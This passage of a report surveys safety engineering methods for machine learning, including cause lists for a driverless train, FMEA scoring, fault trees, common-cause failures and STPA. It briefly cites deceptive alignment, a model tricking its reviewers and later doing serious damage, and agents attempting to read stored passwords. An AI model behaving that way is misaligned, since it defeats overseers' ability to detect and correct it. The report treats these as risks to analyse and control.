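- **Data drift.** Grids differ in size and climate, so engineers would retrain the model for each new location and regularly compare incoming data with the training data.

The case shows that the procedure can lead to specific decisions after an afternoon's worth of interviews, but not that the network missed fewer faults as a result. The robustness discussion assumes that the network fails its test, and nobody measured its performance before and after a repair. The paper's conclusion that the use case "showed the framework's effectiveness" is therefore too strong. The list had also been compiled around this project, so the project was a poor test of whether the list would suit another one.

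Two of the decisions look doubtful when judged by outcomes. Even without any personal data, the network could protect some communities less well than others if its training measurements came mostly from grids in one climate. The discussion of drift suggests as much. The filter closed this question under bias and left it to come up again under drift, whereas a register row such as "poorer fire protection in some districts" would have kept it open. The dashboard helps only when the network raises an alarm. When the network misses a fault, the error that can start a fire, the operator sees nothing.

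### Turning causes into requirements

The 2023 framework leaves a gap between an abstract entry such as "incorrect labels" and the point at which a team can say it has dealt with it. The 2024 paper fills this gap with a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. "Safety concern" is the new name for what the authors had called an AI hazard, and the purpose is now to build a safety case. The team:

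1. selects the concerns that apply to its system;
2. breaks each one into concrete goals;
3. writes verifiable requirements for each goal;
4. applies metrics and repairs over the life cycle until the requirements are met.

A verifiable requirement is one that the evidence either meets or fails. It is often a number and a threshold, but for a procedural fault it can be, for example, that at least *n* independent experts have approved the reasons for a design choice. The team records each concern in a table, along with its stage, requirement, measure and part of the system. An engineer can filter the table to see what is due at a given stage and can also see which concerns no measure covers yet.

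### Wrong labels on a railway track

The paper's example is the driverless train's track detector, a network that marks each pixel of a camera image 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it doesn't. The train needs the result to work out whether an object is in its path. People or software must first label the training images with these 1s and 0s, and they can easily disagree. One annotator might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track.

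Random slips do limited damage, because networks can learn well despite them. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the network can learn them as a pattern. If annotators always stopped marking the track where it enters a shadow, for example, the network might learn that tracks end at shadows. Schnitzer and colleagues accordingly aim to keep random errors under control and eliminate systematic ones. Their chain runs from three goals through five requirements to the evidence:

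| Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A labelling process ensures accurate labels | The process follows quality guidelines | Written guidelines and records of the process |
| | Annotators know the guidelines | Results of a knowledge test |
| Engineers have measured label accuracy and its effect on the model | A human inspector reviews more than *x*% of labels | A report on the reviewed labels |
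| | Inaccurate labels change performance by no more than ε | A comparison of two trained models |
| Software finds inaccurate labels and the team resolves them | Staff correct or remove every image that scores below a threshold *v* | Scores and a record of each correction or removal |

The scores in the last row come from confident learning, a technique that uses a separate model to estimate which labels are wrong. It can miss errors if that model is poor, which is one reason to keep the human inspector.

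The comparison of two models is the most informative item, because it measures what the fault does to the network. It works like this:

1. Engineers take a set of accurately labelled images and make a second copy in which they deliberately damage the labels.
2. They train the same kind of model on each set, with the same architecture and starting weights.
3. They test both models on a third set of images, which is accurately labelled and independent of the first.
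4. They calculate the difference in performance and compare it with the threshold.

In symbols, the requirement is |P(accurate) − P(inaccurate)| ≤ ε, where P is each model's performance on the third set. For the track detector, P is the mean "intersection over union". This score is the area that both the model and the correct label mark as track, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. If the label covers 120 pixels and the model marks 100, of which 90 overlap with the label, the score is 90/130, or about 0.69.

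If the model trained on accurate labels scores 0.91 and the other scores 0.87, the difference is 0.04, so the detector passes with an ε of 0.05 and fails with an ε of 0.03. The method can't determine which threshold is right. The paper leaves the choice to a team of safety, AI and railway experts, and warns that fixed thresholds for one component can give a false sense of confidence, because the component's effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

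A pass also covers only the kinds of error that the engineers introduced. If they damaged labels at random but the real annotators make systematic mistakes, the small difference in scores is not reassuring. The result applies to the real model only if its training set-up matches that of the two experimental models. An average over pixels can also hide the errors that matter most. Track far ahead of the train fills few pixels, so a model could miss all of it with little effect on the score, even though a fast train needs that distance to brake.

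Even so, the chain improves on the 2023 list. An auditor who reads "incorrect labels: resolved" can't tell what anyone did. With the five requirements, the auditor can ask for the annotators' test results, see what *x* was and dispute the value of ε. The paper reports no results for the track detector and doesn't claim that these measures are sufficient. It also acknowledges that breaking an abstract concern into goals can lose something, since nobody can prove that the goals together cover it.

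### What the train project could show

By the end of the project, the landscape for the train had 22 concerns. It adds problems in integrating the software to the 2023 list and drops privacy, data poisoning and the degree of automation. Dropping the degree of automation is understandable because the project assumed a driverless train, but it means that using the list would not lead anyone to ask whether the train should have a driver.

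Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, go through all 22. For 17 of them they name a way to show that developers have dealt with the concern, such as robustness tests, reviews of design choices or trial runs on a test track. They set one aside as irrelevant: concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Their reason is that people won't evolve during the lifetime of a train. The project could not demonstrate the mitigation of the other four:

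| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Problems with synthetic data | A convincing demonstration, in the project or the literature, that simulated images are close enough to real ones |
| Unreliability in corner cases | A way to identify the rare cases, and reliable detection of situations outside the training data |
| Uncertainty | Work on the topic, which the project did not address in this respect |
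| Data drift | Monitoring methods that exist in the literature but that nobody had applied to this train |

These four all concern the difference between the data that developers have and the world in which the train will run. That difference was a main reason for managing causes. Faults inside the development process were easier to close, often with a review or a document.

The gap over synthetic data may also weaken evidence that counts as complete. In the 2024 paper, engineers don't have enough real images of every condition, so they test robustness by altering real images, for example to imitate poor light. According to the paper, someone must then justify the altered images as realistic. Until that is done, a good score in simulated fog is weaker evidence of performance in real fog, even though Zeller and Schnitzer list robustness among the concerns that existing methods can handle.

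The list is also incomplete. Zeller and Schnitzer say that such lists are not meant to be complete, and they recommend adding concerns specific to the system. In *safe.trAIn*, a talk about the project, Zeller (2025) also questioned what machine-learning metrics prove. One slide shows the metrics beside the safety requirements they are supposed to support, with the question "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" No railway standard specifies how an AI system can meet those requirements.

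The landscape is only part of the project's safety case, which has five "pillars". It falls under the pillar for development processes. The other four are different kinds of sensors and algorithms that can make up for each other's errors, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in operation. The team also analysed failures in individual components. The overall 1% target is an outcome limit, like those in aviation and nuclear power.

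Outside assessors have reviewed the safety argument, but not a finished train. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes how its researchers used the landscape in the safety case. The project's partners from TÜV, a group of German inspection organisations, then assessed the safety case as a concept. TÜV NORD assessed an example limited largely to the AI questions. Meller and colleagues report that the assessors found the approach plausible and easy to follow, but had a reservation about the system still being a prototype. The assessment did not establish whether the measures would work in service.

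Such evidence is scarce elsewhere too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the use of safety cases for general-purpose AI as limited and their suitability as contested. It also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. A company that records every cause it fixes may still not know whether the fixes prevented any harm.

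Siemens Mobility still uses the labelling process it developed with Siemens for the train. The project also built software that updates the affected parts of the safety case when engineers change a model or its data. This addresses a practical weakness of long cause lists, which go out of date with every retraining. The software can't replace the expert reviews that the procedural causes need.

Siemens Mobility is also involved in AutomatedTrain, a project on driverless runs to bring trains into service and park them afterwards. The project uses no AI to detect obstacles, which removes most of the 22 concerns from that task. Avoiding AI is the most thorough way to manage the root causes of AI failures where conventional technology is good enough. Meller and colleagues think it isn't yet good enough for a regional train on open track.

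## Failure analysis methods from engineering, applied to machine learning

The Siemens list gives a team causes that other people have already found, but engineers also have methods for finding causes themselves. The two best known are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forward from failures to their effects, and the fault tree, which works backward from an accident to its causes. Both depend on facts about a system that engineers often can't get for a trained network.

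### FMEA, one row at a time

An FMEA covers either a product, part by part, or a process, step by step. The process version suits machine learning better. A trained network has few parts that an engineer can list, but people build it in steps that they can. The team:

1. lists the steps and what each one has to achieve;
2. lists the ways each step can go wrong, which are its failure modes;
3. traces the effect of each failure mode and scores its severity from 1 to 10;
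4. identifies the causes and scores how often they occur, again from 1 to 10;
5. lists the existing checks and scores detection, where 10 means that the failure would almost certainly slip through;
6. ranks the rows, acts on the most urgent and scores them again afterwards.

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the German car industry, adds planning at the start and a written report at the end.

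Here is one row for the driverless train's track detector, with invented scores:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Process step | Annotators mark the track in each training image |
| Failure mode | They stop marking where the track enters a shadow |
| Effect | The network learns that track ends at shadows, and the train ignores an obstacle beyond one |
| Severity | 9 |
| Cause | The labelling guidelines don't mention shadows |
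| Occurrence | 4 |
| Existing check | An inspector reviews 2% of the images, chosen at random |
| Detection | 7 |
| Product of the scores | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |
| Action | Add shadows to the guidelines, and inspect a separate sample of images that contain them |
| Scores after the action | 9, 3 and 4, with a product of 108 |

The row records both a root cause and an outcome, which the chatbot company's register entry did not. Severity stays at 9 because better labels make the accident less likely without making it less deadly. To lower the severity, the designers would have to change the train, for example by making it slower.

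Most of this applies to machine learning. People can list the steps of a labelling process, imagine how each could go wrong and check whether anyone would notice. The occurrence score is harder to estimate. A bolt manufacturer has records of how often bolts crack, but nobody has records of how often new labelling guidelines omit something important. The effect is also partly a guess, because bad labels affect the train only through the model's training, and nobody can work out the result on paper. The Siemens method, which trains one model on good labels and another on damaged ones, would measure that effect.

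FMEA also has an older weakness. It examines failures one at a time and doesn't consider events that cause damage only in combination, as Barsalou (2022) notes in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*.

### Why carmakers stopped multiplying the scores

An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, so the team needs a way to rank them. For decades the usual way was the risk priority number, the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores. Its flaw is that it can rank a failure that could kill somebody the same as a nuisance. For example, a failure with severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 4 gets 72, and so does one with severity 3, occurrence 6 and detection 4.

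The scores are ranks, so they record only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) describes its scores as "expert-assigned ordinal quantities rather than directly measured physical risks". If a team renumbered its severity scale so that 9 became 90 and 10 became 100, the order of the ranks would stay the same. But a failure with a severity of 9 and an overall score of 72 would now score 720, while a failure with a lower severity and the same overall score would stay at 72.

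In June 2019 AIAG (2019), an American car industry group, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA. The handbook replaces the product with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which the team looks up in a table. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. If a row is high, the team must act or write down why the existing controls are enough. These examples follow the table as reproduced in Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*:

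| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 | High |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 | Low |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 | Low |

The new method correctly separates the first two failures, but it doesn't separate the rare lethal failure from the frequent nuisance in the last two rows, because the table treats a low occurrence and a fairly good check as enough. The row in the labelling example drops from high to low after the action, even though its product is still above 100, a common threshold for requiring more work.

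Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores to compare the two methods. A threshold of 100 would have required action on 5,141 of them, while 3,199 had a high action priority. A team using the threshold would not have acted on 249 of the high-priority combinations, because their scores multiplied to less than 100. Real scores are not random, and a company whose products can kill people will have a larger share of high-priority rows than the simulation did.

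For AI, the most worrying part of the table is that very rare failures, those with an occurrence score of 1, get a low priority however severe they are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers and the model later does serious damage in pursuit of its own goals. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. If these are scored 10, 1 and 10, the action priority is low, but raising the occurrence score to 2 makes it high. Nobody has the data to tell a 1 from a 2 for this kind of failure, which is another reason to pick out extreme harms by their severity alone.

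### FMEA for pipelines and agents

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply the process version to the development of a machine learning model. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving vehicle company. They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and list failures and remedies for each. If data collection takes too long, for example, engineers may train the model on images from the wrong season. If the camera and radar clocks are out of sync, the two sensors will place the same car in different positions.

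Schmitt and colleagues say that machine learning experts already know most of the remedies but tend to apply them after a model has performed badly. The FMEA makes them consider the failures beforehand, but only for the steps on its list. Labelling was not a separate step among the eleven, so a team could have worked through all of them without writing the row about shadows.

The next version, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), fills this gap. It adds a step for constructing the correct answers or reward signals that a model learns from, and a "Step Zero" in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. It also rewrites the scoring criteria because the traditional ones were ambiguous for machine learning. The paper illustrates the additions with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

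Other proposals deal with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a table of twelve failure modes with their causes, warning signals and controls, but no scores. For "unsafe actions", the causes include ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions. An attempt to read stored passwords is a warning signal, and the controls include asking a person to confirm the action and making it reversible. They also refuse to calculate failure rates from incident reports unless somebody has recorded how many tasks the agents performed, since ten incidents could come from a hundred tasks or a million.

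AI agents are hard to analyze with any method that examines a system part by part. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it, though every part worked roughly as designed. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of faults in real agent software, found that failures rarely stay within one component. An FMEA can list the connections between components as separate rows if the analysts think of them, whereas STPA starts from these connections.

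Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use FMEA's severity ratings once a system is running, to decide which of its monitors' findings people should read. Their test system checked company accounts for unrecorded debts. It processed 120 bundles of invented documents, some with planted errors, in 220 runs. Fixed rules sent 243 findings to human investigators and 10,210 to automatic tracking, a 43-fold reduction in the number people had to read.

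The saving is less impressive than it sounds because the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones. Defects in the connections between the system's stages hid the difference. As a result, the findings that the rules rated most severe and sent to people concerned these defects rather than the accounting errors the system was meant to catch. Boston and colleagues conclude that a team should repair the connections first. This advice is sound, but it comes from one early-stage system with known defects.

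### Drawing a fault tree

A fault tree starts with a single unwanted event at the top. The analyst draws its possible causes below it and joins them with gates. An OR gate means any one of the events below is enough, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen. The analyst repeats this for each event until further detail would add nothing useful.

A car might have two separate detectors, one using a camera and the other a radar, either of which can trigger the brakes. The top event is "the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian", and an OR gate connects it to "the brakes fail" and "nothing triggers the brakes". An AND gate connects "nothing triggers the brakes" to "the camera detector misses the person" and "the radar detector misses the person".

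The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. In this tree, one set contains only the brake failure and the other contains both misses. A set with one event is a single point of failure, because that event alone produces the top event. The analyst estimates the probability of the top event by adding up the probabilities of the sets, which is accurate enough when those probabilities are all small.

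NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an update of the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), reports that often only 10 to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the probability of the top event, the failure being analyzed. A team that identifies these events can stop spending money on the rest. The handbook also warns that a fault tree covers only one top event and the causes that the analyst considered realistic.

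Engineers can use a fault tree for a system that contains a neural network, as long as the network appears as a single box near the bottom of the tree. They have to define what counts as a failure, because a detector outputs a confidence score, while each event in a fault tree either happens or doesn't. In a car that brakes for pedestrians, for example, a failure could mean that the detector hasn't registered a person by the time the car has to start braking.

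Fault tree analysis works badly below the box for the car's neural network failing to detect a person. The network has millions of parameters, and none of them breaks the way a valve does. Root causes such as skewed training data don't fit the tree's gates either. An OR gate passes a failure upward every time one of its inputs occurs, but skewed data only makes a missed detection more likely. The car will still detect most people of the kinds that are rare in its training images.

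### Two detectors with the same training data

Suppose each of the car's two detectors misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given pedestrian is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. This reduction is the usual reason for adding a second detector.

Now suppose that 10% of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as training data that contains few children. The common cause defeats both detectors at once. Engineers often calculate its effect with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of failures that have a common cause and *p* is each detector's miss rate:

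P(both miss) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With β = 0.1 and *p* = 0.01, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 1.08 in 1,000, almost all of it from the common cause, and is roughly eleven times the figure for independent misses.

| Detectors | Share of misses with a common cause | People missed by every detector, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0 |
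| 2 | 5% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 10% | 10.8 |
| 3 | 10% | 10.0 |

Even a 1% share of common-cause misses doubles the rate. In this example, a third detector with the same blind spot barely lowers the rate, whereas halving the share of common-cause misses nearly halves it. The company would do better to collect different training data than to buy another sensor. This is one of the strongest arguments for looking at root causes, since a safeguard added to prevent an outcome can have the same fault it is meant to protect against.

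Safety engineers learned about common cause failures from hardware. NASA gives the example of identical valves that can all fail at once because of one manufacturing defect. The nuclear industry has led the work on such failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the industry's first guideline to 1975.

The model is less accurate for neural networks than for valves. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that it assumes a common cause makes every component in the group fail, but a person in dark clothes at night makes a miss more likely for several camera detectors without guaranteeing it for any of them. Engineers can avoid the assumption by running both detectors on the same labelled examples and counting the people both miss. Among 10,000 pedestrians, they should expect about 1 shared miss if the misses are independent and about 11 if a tenth have a common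 cause. But if the test images also contain few children, the count will be too low because it will include few of the children both detectors would miss.

The same problem arises when one AI agent checks another's work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. They warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components without evidence that their failures are independent.

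### When nothing is broken

Car safety engineers used to concentrate on malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the braking software. The main standard for malfunctions is ISO 26262. But a pedestrian detector can miss a child even when every part works and the software has no bugs, because its neural network isn't good enough. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022), ISO 26262 didn't deal adequately with systems that must understand their surroundings. Standards writers developed ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", to cover limits in performance and awareness.

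ISO 21448 divides the cause of such an accident into two parts. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system's specification or performance, such as poor detection of small figures. A triggering condition is something in the driving situation that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk. The accident requires both, because poor detection of small figures does no harm on an empty motorway and a good detector can cope with the child.

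Engineers can therefore intervene at more than one point. They can retrain the network to reduce the insufficiency, or narrow the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the car may drive itself) so that the car never meets the triggering condition. They can also lower the car's speed near schools, which limits the harm if the insufficiency and the triggering condition coincide. Only retraining removes a root cause in the data or the design of the network.

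Engineers don't anticipate every dangerous situation, so ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones through testing and analysis, though they can't show that they have found them all.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. Engineers have to turn the whole car's safety goals into requirements for the AI component, and then for its data. They manage datasets through a separate life cycle, much as they would manage a safety-critical part. They also have to argue that the component is safe enough and keep checking it after the car is on the road. If the written data requirements covered children, a shortage of children in the pedestrian detector's training images would violate them.

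Schmitt and colleagues complained in 2025 that the car standards require analysis of the machine learning process without specifying techniques. They proposed their FMEA as one way to do this analysis, and the 2026 version shows which FMEA documents could help meet the requirements of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

Carmakers look for causes only after they have ranked the outcomes. Under ISO 26262, engineers first list hazardous events, such as the car not braking for a pedestrian. They rate each one by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in that situation, and whether the driver or others involved could avoid the accident. The ratings determine how rigorous the later work has to be. Adler and Klaes describe a similar order for industrial machinery, where engineers rate the risk of each failure before choosing measures against it. Engineers use FMEAs and fault trees only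 after that, to find out what to change. Schmitt and colleagues moved closer to this order by putting a hazard analysis before the first step of their pipeline.

In car safety, the two approaches in this report are therefore stages of the same job. Ranking possible accidents gives engineers a reason to work harder on the brakes than on the radio, but they still have to fix the faults that could cause those accidents.

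### What a learned component lacks

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees work best when engineers know how often each part fails. They can run a thousand relays until the relays wear out and predict fairly well how the next thousand will behave. A neural network doesn't wear out, and its failure rate depends on its inputs. For a network in a self-driving car, that rate can change when the car moves to another city or when winter comes.

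Pan and colleagues illustrate how unsteady such rates can be. They analysed 479 disengagements, occasions when a test car left autonomous mode, that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. If disengagements were independent, the monthly counts would vary around the fitted trend about as much as the model of random events predicts. The variance was about twice the predicted level for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. After correcting for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change, though Cruise and Pony AI had still improved. A disengagement is not a crash, and the data is old, but anyone who put a single failure rate for these cars into a fault tree would have been overconfident.

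Updates add to the testing required. The driverless train's detector would need new tests after every retraining, and Pan and colleagues say that changing a prompt or a tool also requires retesting.

Engineers also lack a complete specification. Adler and Klaes give the example of a mobile robot in an open work yard. Its designers can specify how it should avoid people and forklifts, but if they never thought of cyclists, the robot could follow its specification exactly and still hit one. An FMEA won't reveal the problem unless somebody on the team thinks of cyclists, because a failure mode is a departure from what the system is supposed to do.

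Safety integrity levels (SILs) are a poor fit for machine learning for related reasons. Many safety standards assign each safety function a SIL based on the risk if the function fails, then list development measures for that level. At SIL 4, the strictest, the target is between one failure in 10,000 uses and one in 100,000. Adler and Klaes say that networks for common classification tasks usually get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong, even after engineers have applied many of the standard measures. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the highest failure rate allowed at SIL 4.

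That comparison needs care because the SIL targets apply to random hardware faults. The standards treat software faults as systematic and set no such figure for them, but list measures for conventional code instead. Nobody has stated how effective those measures are, so nobody can say which measures for a neural network would be equally good. A car's camera also takes many images as the car approaches a person, so one misclassified image is not the same as one failure of a safety function. The misses are far from independent, though, because those images show the same person in much the same light.

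Adler and Klaes recommend that each manufacturer write an assurance case, the general form of the safety case used for the driverless train, to argue for the measures it has chosen. This lets engineers choose measures that suit the network, but an auditor then has to judge an argument, which is harder than checking whether the manufacturer applied the measures in a table.

### What practitioners thought of the methods

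For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess or reduce the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer first asked how they worked. She then spent about five minutes introducing each of two methods, FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with that of a new surgical technique, and asked how they would apply the two methods to a system they had assessed.

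Most participants already started from outcomes. They used published research and brainstorming to map the harms a system might do to people, and engineers then tested the model for some of those harms. One product manager said that sociologists tend to think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure, which slowed their discussions.

The participants liked the structure of both methods. They easily named failure modes, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but were less sure that they could find all of them. Some suggested going through the development process step by step, as Schmitt and colleagues later did, because the functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries. Several wanted the effect column to include who is affected, since a failure can do little damage to the company but serious harm to a user. One researcher objected to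 scoring likelihood at all, because nobody could say whether some risks were 10% or 90% likely.

They also wondered how either method could work for a model without a defined use. A team can list what a food-logging app has to do, but not everything people will ask a general-purpose language model to do. The team could instead analyse each product built on the model separately, but this leaves the model's developer with an incomplete analysis, because other companies decide what those products are.

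Many of the obstacles were mainly organizational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk analysis can delay a launch. Some ethics reviews were optional. People who found a problem often had no authority to fix it, and it wasn't always clear who was responsible for a dataset that several teams used. One product manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and change their incentives before engineers could do this work themselves. Participants wanted evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it, partly because many already knew something like FMEA.

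These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, mostly at large companies in North America. The paper also describes FMEA's detection scale backwards, with 10 for the failures that are easiest to detect, which would move those failures up the ranking. No participant carried out a full analysis of a real system, so the interviews can't show whether an FMEA would have found a danger that the participants' own lists of harms had missed.

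## The objection that accidents come from interactions

FMEA and fault trees are used mainly to find parts that could fail, but some accidents happen when no part fails. In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander was descending with software that had to shut off its engines at touchdown. The sensors that detected touchdown were so sensitive that unfolding the legs also triggered them. Engineers could expect this false signal, but the software's requirements left it out. The programmers had also started the software early to spread the processor's work more evenly. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the engines shut off 40 metres above the surface. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as specified.

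Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, uses accidents like this one to argue that safety is a property of a whole system and not of its components. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, even if doing so is dangerous. A chemical plant, for example, may make its product without interruption while releasing poison into the air. Unreliable behaviour can also be safe, as when operators prevent an accident by ignoring an unsafe procedure. Reliability and safety can conflict, since a stronger pressure tank bursts less often but does more damage when it bursts. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that FMEA is the wrong tool for analysing safety.

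The objection applies to outcome-based registers too, because they list each outcome in a separate row. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. A register might assign falls to one owner and fires to another, and each owner's control could make the other's harm more likely. The handbook also describes a 2013 aircraft battery malfunction that shut down the unit powering the valves and fans that should have cleared the smoke. The manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. A register row for cabin smoke that listed a very low likelihood and a ventilation system as the control would have looked complete.

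Root causes still matter. The Polar Lander crash had one, because complete requirements would have prevented it. Leveson's argument is therefore stronger against a search for broken parts than against the Siemens list, which includes faults in requirements and specifications. But an engineer who read "inadequate performance requirements" on a checklist still wouldn't know which requirement was missing. To find it, someone had to think about the legs, the sensors and the software's start time together.

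### Why investigators stop at a person or a part

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Leveson gives several reasons why investigators stop at a particular event. It may be a familiar kind of failure, a departure from a standard, or the first thing that anyone feels able to fix. The information may run out, often when the investigation reaches a person, because the causes of someone's decisions are hard to trace. Going further back may also embarrass the organisation.

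In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor gave way, taking the control cables with it, but the pilot landed safely. Government investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door. It decided only to stop handlers from forcing the door, even though a badly closed door could look properly closed from outside and the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died. The American regulator ordered a change to every DC-10 only after that crash.

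The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people in 1984. The company and the Indian government both blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without a safety disk in place. The maintenance department was responsible for inserting the disk, and managers had eliminated the job of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. They had also turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable and raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to allow for the warmer storage. The water curtain meant to knock down escaping gas reached 50 feet at most, but the gas came out at 108 feet. Leveson argues that if the worker hadn't triggered the accident, something else would have.

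An investigator of an AI failure could stop just as early. The Siemens entry "poor model design choices" points to a developer and does not require the investigator to ask who set the deadline. The problem extends beyond famous disasters. Embrey and Henderson (2004), in *Addressing the Problems of Root Cause Analysis*, surveyed accident investigation across British industry and found that only a small proportion of companies systematically addressed underlying causes.

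### Each cause necessary, none sufficient

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook (1998) rejects the idea of a single root cause. Dangerous systems acquire many layers of defence, so a catastrophe usually requires several small failures to combine. Each failure is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient. "Post-accident attribution to a 'root cause' is fundamentally wrong", Cook writes, and he traces the practice to a social need to blame something specific. Hindsight makes the error worse, because people who know the outcome think the warning signs were obvious.

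Engineers who run large websites have adopted the argument. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) adds that the people who built a failed system are often uncomfortable discussing mistakes and want the investigation to end quickly, which encourages a simple answer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* compares the result to "whack a mole", in which a company keeps fixing symptoms and having the same accident.

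Cook's premise that every cause was necessary also supports a conclusion Cook doesn't draw, that removing any one cause would have prevented the accident. Cook answers that the mixture of hidden flaws changes all the time, so exactly the same accident was already unlikely to happen again, and that the repair may make the system more complicated.

Repairing one flaw achieves less when a system has many. Suppose a system has *n* hidden flaws and any *k* of them together cause an accident. Removing one flaw eliminates *k*/*n* of the dangerous combinations. With 5 flaws and 3 per accident, the number of combinations drops from 10 to 4, or 60%. With 30 flaws, it drops from 4,060 to 3,654, or only 10%. This calculation treats every combination as equally likely, which is rarely true. A flaw that contributes to many combinations, such as training data shared by two detectors, is worth much more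 effort than an average flaw.

Cook is also writing about systems with many defences, such as hospitals and power stations. But a company's chatbot may have only one filter between the model and the customer. Two faults are then enough for a leak, and fixing either one is a substantial improvement.

### STPA in four steps

STPA is Leveson and Thomas's method for finding dangerous interactions before an accident. It treats safety as a control problem. People and machines have to keep the system out of dangerous states, and the analyst looks for ways they might fail to.

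1. **Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system list the losses they won't accept, which can include privacy or reputation as well as lives. The analysts then name the hazards, in STPA's sense of dangerous system states. They usually need no more than seven to ten. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw who or what controls each process. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Its commands go down the diagram and feedback comes back up. Each controller acts on a process model, meaning its picture of the current situation.
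3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why a controller might act unsafely, for example because of false feedback or a wrong process model. They also ask why a correct command might not have its intended effect.

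*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) analyzes a lander crash like the Polar Lander's. The unsafe control action is the computer's command to disable the thruster while the craft is still in the air. The computer gives this command because vibration from the unfolding legs has produced a touchdown signal, so its process model shows the craft as already on the ground. An engineer therefore needs to describe the dangerous command first, and then search for its cause.

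Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, a second constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Neither constraint prescribes a particular filter or monitor, so designers can compare solutions.

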